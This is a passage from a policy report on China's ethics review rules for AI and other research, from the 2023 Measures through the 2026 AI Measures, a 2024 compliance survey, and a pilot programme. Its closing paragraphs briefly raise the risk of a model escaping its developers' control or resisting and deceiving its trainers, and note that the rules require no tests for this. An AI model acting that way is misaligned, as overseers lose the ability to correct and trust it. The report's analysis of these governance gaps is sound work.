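| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final text |
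|---|---|---|
| Expertise on the committee | Includes ethics, law and sociology | Includes ethics and law |
| Algorithms | Research and development must follow principles such as fairness | Adds use, state requirements and users' rights |
| Changes that affect a project's risk | If the committee reviews the project again, it must pass before work continues | New review when necessary, with no express ban on continuing |
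| Special rules from other ministries | Prevail if no less strict than the Measures | Prevail if they fit the "spirit" of the Measures |
| Obstructing a review | Not named as a violation | Named as a violation |

The final text is stricter than the draft on algorithms but looser elsewhere. The change on modified projects matters most for software, because developers may alter a model many times after its first approval. They still may not go beyond what the committee approved, but the draft was clearer that work should wait for the new decision. Gu and colleagues think the reference to "spirit" gives ministries more freedom to decide how strict review should be in their own industries, and indirectly gives companies more leeway.

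### Objections to the design

Many of the objections arise because the company appoints and pays the people who review it. Committees elsewhere have sometimes coped badly with pressure from their employers. Zhou and colleagues write that some Chinese research institutions stamped grant applications without a real review because the deadlines left no time for one. A company about to launch a product would put its committee under similar pressure. Zhao (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, also describes ethics review in practice as formalistic and hollow, but blames vague rules about what to review and by what standard.

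An internal committee knows the product and can step in early, when changes are easier to make. The Measures also require members to withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict of interest. But they do not protect a member whom the company removes for voting against a project, or require the committee to publish its decisions. A company could also follow every rule on composition and still choose only people who are unlikely to object.

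Expert re-review is the better answer, at least for listed projects. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* argued in 2022 that it was unreasonable to expect institutional committees to settle major ethical issues. Zhou and colleagues welcome the expert panels as a move away from letting each organisation judge itself, but worry that panels will apply different standards. The bioethicist Zhai Xiaomei called in 2019 for two further tiers of approval for emerging biotechnologies, and later defended the Measures as a member of the national ethics commission. *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review* (Jiang Chenglong, 2023) reports that she said the Measures gave different fields a common benchmark.

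However, the panels see only what companies send them. The company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, and if it wrongly decides that a project is not, no panel reviews the project and it is not registered. Zhou and colleagues call it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report these projects themselves, since some will evade review and others will overlook the duty. The Measures let anyone complain to the company or the authorities, which could help if an employee knows about a hidden project, though the public usually won't know about it.

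Ma argues in *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究* that fixed review rules do not suit fast-changing technology. MOST's power to revise the list and the regular follow-up checks partly address this objection, but both depend on someone noticing that a risk has changed.

The penalties are weaker than the list of violations suggests. Articles 47 and 48 prohibit forging an approval (as He Jiankui did), starting work without one, exceeding its scope, and abusing a position on a committee, but they set no fines of their own and leave the punishment to other laws and regulations.

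Gu and colleagues point to Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which covers research that violates ethics. Its penalties overlap with those in the Opinions, but the authorities can also confiscate unlawful income and, in serious cases, publicise the violation, impose administrative penalties and temporarily bar the offender from applying for related permits.

Being barred from permits could hurt even a company that takes no public money, but a company that only fails to register its committee probably risks little more than an order to register it. If a missing review leads to harm, the company could face compensation claims or a criminal case under other laws, but only after the harm the review was meant to prevent.

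Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. A company must investigate its own staff first. If the company or its head is the suspect, the case goes to the body above it or, for a private company with no such body, to the provincial science department. National ministries also supervise their own industries. *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》* (Gu, You and Zheng, 2023), a commentary on the draft, found this division of powers unclear. The final text put MOST in charge of overall guidance but left the division below it unchanged, so a provincial science department and an industry ministry could each expect the other to act.

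## Putting the rules into practice, 2024 to 2026

### Registration and local rules

The registration platform was the first part of the new system to be developed. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China wrote its user manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册*, in November 2023, just before the 2023 Measures took effect. The platform has separate sections for organisations, their committees and projects on the re-review list. For a listed project, the research team enters the plan, and the committee adds the results of its own review and the expert re-review. The organisation's administrator then forwards the file to MOST or sends it back.

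Officials can search these records by name and status. Their list of committees shows how many members each one has, so they could find undersized committees in minutes. The manual describes accounts for officials, administrators, committees and researchers but no public view, so outsiders apparently can't check whether a company has registered. MOST does not appear to have published how many committees have registered. Neither the manual nor the 2026 AI Measures requires any authority to publish figures on committees, expert re-reviews or penalties.

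Local governments had to get organisations to use the system. Shanghai issued a notice in January 2024 telling them to register. Shenzhen's plan of November 2024, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案*, put the city's innovation bureau in charge of day-to-day coordination and provided for an expert advisory committee. Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued more detailed review guidelines, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, in December 2024, effective 1 February 2025.

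The Chongqing guidelines mostly repeat the 2023 Measures, including the rule on who needs a committee. But they define the AI activities that need a review far more broadly, covering the management, development, supply and use of AI, including sales, procurement and consumption. Read literally, the guidelines would require an ethics review when a shop buys a chatbot. The bureau is unlikely to intend to enforce this. The wording probably comes from a national AI ethics code that the guidelines cite, which gave general advice on conduct.

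The forms attached to the guidelines require an organisation to send the bureau details of its committee within 30 days of setting it up, including how many members specialise in AI, ethics and law. By 31 March each year, the organisation must also report the committee's budget, its meetings and training sessions, and the number of projects it handled under each procedure. The annual form has no box for rejections. The committee's record of each project includes its decision, so the bureau could check for rejections by asking for those records.

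### A survey of 313 organisations

The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026), published in a Chinese medical ethics journal. The China National Center for Biotechnology Development ran the survey between May and July 2024, five to eight months after the 2023 Measures took effect. Each organisation submitted one questionnaire, which the head of its ethics committee or ethics office was supposed to complete. Of the 386 responses, 313 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and organisations that did not work in fields such as medicine, life sciences or AI.

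| Type of organisation | Surveyed | With an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical institutions | 53 | 53 (100%) | 0 |
| Universities | 99 | 86 (86.9%) | 10 |
| Research institutes | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 9 |
| Companies | 89 | 17 (19.1%) | 13 |

Only four of the 89 companies had a committee as large as the 2023 Measures require. Just over half (47) had internal rules on science and technology ethics, and most of those rules were operating procedures for research on people or laboratory animals. More than 30 percent of the companies had never given staff ethics training.

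The same companies gave much more positive answers about risk. All but five said they actively assessed the risks of their research, and 67 said they had a system for monitoring ethical risks. These answers could be true, since a company can assess risks without a committee. But the figures on committees are probably more reliable, because it is easier to say yes to a general question about risk than to invent a committee with a certain number of members.

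The 19.1 percent figure is not a compliance rate, because a company whose research isn't sensitive does not need its own committee. The survey does not report how many of the other 72 companies were in that group or had commissioned reviews from elsewhere. The finding on committee size is clearer, because the 2023 Measures require every committee to have at least seven members.

The survey is less informative about AI companies. Xia and colleagues sent the questionnaire to organisations that had worked on state-funded projects in biomedicine and population health since 2016, and they do not say how many of the 89 companies developed AI. The rate among AI companies could be higher, because a drug company often tests its products in a hospital whose committee reviews the trial, and so has less need for a committee of its own. It could also be lower, because biomedical companies have been subject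 to ethics review for much longer. The survey may also have missed organisations that had nobody in charge of ethics to answer it.

Still, if most companies doing publicly funded medical research had no committee in mid-2024, most small AI companies probably had none either. SenseTime and the large internet firms are not representative of the rest of the industry, because they have more money and get more public attention. An earlier survey found ethics bodies at 1 percent of companies in 2018, but the two surveys' samples are too different to show how much companies have improved since then.

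The researchers visited some of the organisations and heard complaints about a shortage of trained reviewers, inconsistent standards and the lack of a full system for recognising reviews done elsewhere. The 2026 AI Measures are meant to address the shortage and the inconsistency. They add little on recognition, since the 2023 Measures already provided for partners in a joint project to recognise each other's reviews.

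### What the 2026 AI Measures changed

The 2026 AI Measures are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day, about two weeks before their publication. They build on the 2023 Measures, which still apply to anything the new text doesn't cover. MOST keeps overall responsibility for science and technology ethics, but MIIT now leads on AI. MIIT knows the industry well and is also responsible for helping it grow. The first article of the Measures lists the healthy development of the AI industry among their aims.

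The biggest practical change is that provincial authorities and national ministries can set up service centres at existing organisations, with full-time staff who know how to review AI. A company uses a centre if it has no committee or if its committee cannot handle the case. Previously, it had to find another organisation whose committee was willing to do the review. A centre's reviewers do not work for the company they are reviewing, which removes one source of pressure. But the Measures do not specify who pays for the review or whether a company can choose a centre for its leniency.

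The government can also ask a centre to carry out an expert re-review. A centre may not re-review a project if it did the first review, since it would be checking its own work.

The application has also become more specific to AI. The project leader must explain how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system and who is likely to use it. Reviewers then concentrate on six subjects:

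- **Human wellbeing:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system are reasonable, and whether the team has taken steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨).
- **Control and reliability:** whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, and whether users can direct it and step in.
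- **Transparency:** whether the team reasonably discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and uses effective methods to make it easier to explain.
- **Accountability:** whether logs record enough to trace each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the team protects private data throughout.

Algorithmic exploitation usually means using software to put excessive pressure on workers, such as by giving couriers less and less time for each delivery. The six subjects are more concrete than the single paragraph on algorithms in the 2023 Measures. For example, a reviewer can check whether a system keeps logs. But the Measures still set no threshold for unacceptable bias.

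The AI re-review list consists of the last three of the seven items on the 2023 list: human-machine fusion systems, systems that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in risky settings. MIIT and MOST can revise the AI list together.

The list is the same in the August 2025 draft, which appears in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The draft had five review subjects, without a separate one for privacy, and did not stop a centre from re-reviewing its own decision. The final text is stronger on both points but weaker on misuse. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final version covers only its expected application.

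The final text also adds the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information to those under which authorities can punish violations. The draft named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. A company that mishandles data could therefore face heavier penalties. The change probably matters little for a company that only skips a review, since that does not in itself break a data law.

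### Two claims about the new rules

Under Article 9 of the new AI ethics rules, organisations engaged in AI activities should establish an ethics committee "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, which requires one only if the research touches a sensitive area. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an English commentary with a full translation, leaves out this condition and says that every company developing AI must now have a committee.

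The duty to set up a committee is probably not universal. It would be if the reference to Article 4 covered only how to set one up, but that reading is strained. Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures directs organisations without a committee to use a service centre, and does not treat the lack of a committee as a breach. MIIT's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), describes the new text as following the general rules of 2023 and does not mention a wider duty.

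Article 9 did change its test for which organisations need a committee. The draft required one only from organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", which a small company could have taken to mean enough money and staff. The final text bases the requirement on whether the research is sensitive, so a start-up doing sensitive research can no longer cite a lack of resources as a reason not to have a committee. The 2026 AI Measures do not define "sensitive" either.

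Geopolitechs also says that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the authorities. The 2026 AI Measures do not require this, and mention filing only in Article 26, which removes a requirement. Officials who handle filings may still ask about ethics review, as Zhong Lun's 2023 account suggests. If so, the request comes from other rules or from administrative habit.

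### When a chatbot can skip expert re-review

Article 26 lets some projects on the re-review list skip the expert panel. The project must already be subject to registration, filing or administrative approval in an area such as deep synthesis (AI-made images, audio and video), algorithmic recommendation or generative AI services. That process must also cover compliance with science and technology ethics, as a condition of approval or as part of what it regulates.

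A public chatbot that can discuss politics probably belongs on the re-review list because it could influence public opinion. But China already regulates chatbots as generative AI services, and if that regulation covers ethics, the company developing the chatbot can go without the panel's review. The company must still get approval from its own committee or a service centre, register the project, and have it checked about every six months.

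MIIT presents the waiver as a way to reduce the burden on companies, and having two groups of officials and experts ask the same questions achieves little. But the two checks may not be equivalent. Ethics review is supposed to happen before research begins, while a company normally files a generative AI service when the service is ready for the public, after the company has spent the money and built the model. The Measures also do not say which filing systems cover ethics well enough to qualify, so the waiver's scope depends largely on how officials interpret the second condition.

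A generous reading of the exemption for products covered by other rules would strip the item on public opinion of most of its practical effect for internet companies, because those rules already cover their chatbots and news feeds. The panels would be left mainly with the other two items. A headset that changes its wearer's mood or software that runs a hospital queue without human approval would still need expert re-review, unless one of the other systems also covered the product. A model that could sway public opinion but that the company did not plan to release would probably need re-review too.

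### The pilot programme and the latest developments

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot programme for AI ethics review. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) reported that the programme would run for six months from 1 June, in provinces with national pilot zones for AI innovation and application.

MLex describes the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to conduct reviews. The tasks listed in Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) sound less strict. Provinces are to refine their own rules, guide organisations in setting up committees, explore creating service centres and improve reporting. The notice also calls for a national network to monitor AI ethics risks and warn the pilot cities about them. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the programme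 should produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases.

The case database may be the most useful of these. Committees have principles but few precedents, and examples of what other committees approved or refused would help them decide similar projects consistently. The six months ended around the start of December 2026, and MIIT does not yet appear to have published an evaluation.

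At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, developers released a new version of Yijian (一鉴), an AI system that helps with ethics reviews. CCTV News reported in *伦理协同规则 中国人工智能治理走在最前沿* (2026) that it now covers the ethics of AI as well as basic research, with a focus on medical uses. Such a tool could help a small committee find problems it would have missed, but it could also make it easier to produce a convincing review that nobody has thought about.

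Some local governments are also including ethics review in draft legislation. *Outlook*, a weekly news magazine, reported in *AI立法地方探路* (October 2026) that Jiangsu, Guangdong, Hangzhou and several other places were preparing AI bills. The bills cover ethics review, model safety assessments, algorithm filing and the labelling of AI-made content. If they pass, ethics review will have a firmer legal basis in those places than ministries' trial measures can provide.

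On 27 November, scholars and officials founded the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai. The 2022 Opinions had called for such a society, according to Xinhua's *推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立* (2026), and founding it took more than four and a half years. The society plans to work on standards, training and professional advice.

### How well observers think the system works

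In one of the more favourable assessments, Geopolitechs argues that the 2026 AI Measures turn broad principles into something companies can carry out and authorities can audit, and that service centres let a company buy in expertise it lacks. It also compares the continuing checks on AI projects to the regulation of medicines. The point about service centres is persuasive, given what the 2024 survey found. The comparison with medicines goes too far, because a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new drug, whereas most AI projects need only the approval of a committee that the AI company appointed.

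Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was more sceptical at the new society's first conference. According to *Science and Technology Daily*'s *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026), she argued that science and technology ethics has plenty of consensus but not enough action, because the principles come without specific measures and are hard to apply. She wanted markets, society and citizens to share the work of governance, with the government responsible for the most important prohibitions.

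The quality of the reviewers is another worry. Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told *China Science Daily* (*AI与伦理*, August 2026) that the ability of medical ethics committees varies widely between institutions. Medicine is where ethics committees have had the most practice. Committees at AI companies are mostly newer, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better.

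The reviews might also cover catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes its developers' control. Concordia AI thought in 2023 that China could use its governance tools to address such risks, and the 2026 AI Measures give committees some grounds for considering them. The Measures cover risks to life, health and public order, and direct reviewers to consider whether a system is robust and whether users can intervene. A committee can also suspend a project if its risks change.

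But the Measures don't require committees to test for dangerous abilities. The question about control covers whether users can direct the product, not whether a capable model would resist or deceive the people training it. The AI re-review list still has no item for general-purpose models, and the final text no longer requires applicants to assess misuse. A company training a model that is very good at finding security holes in software could satisfy the form's question about expected use by saying the model will help programmers.
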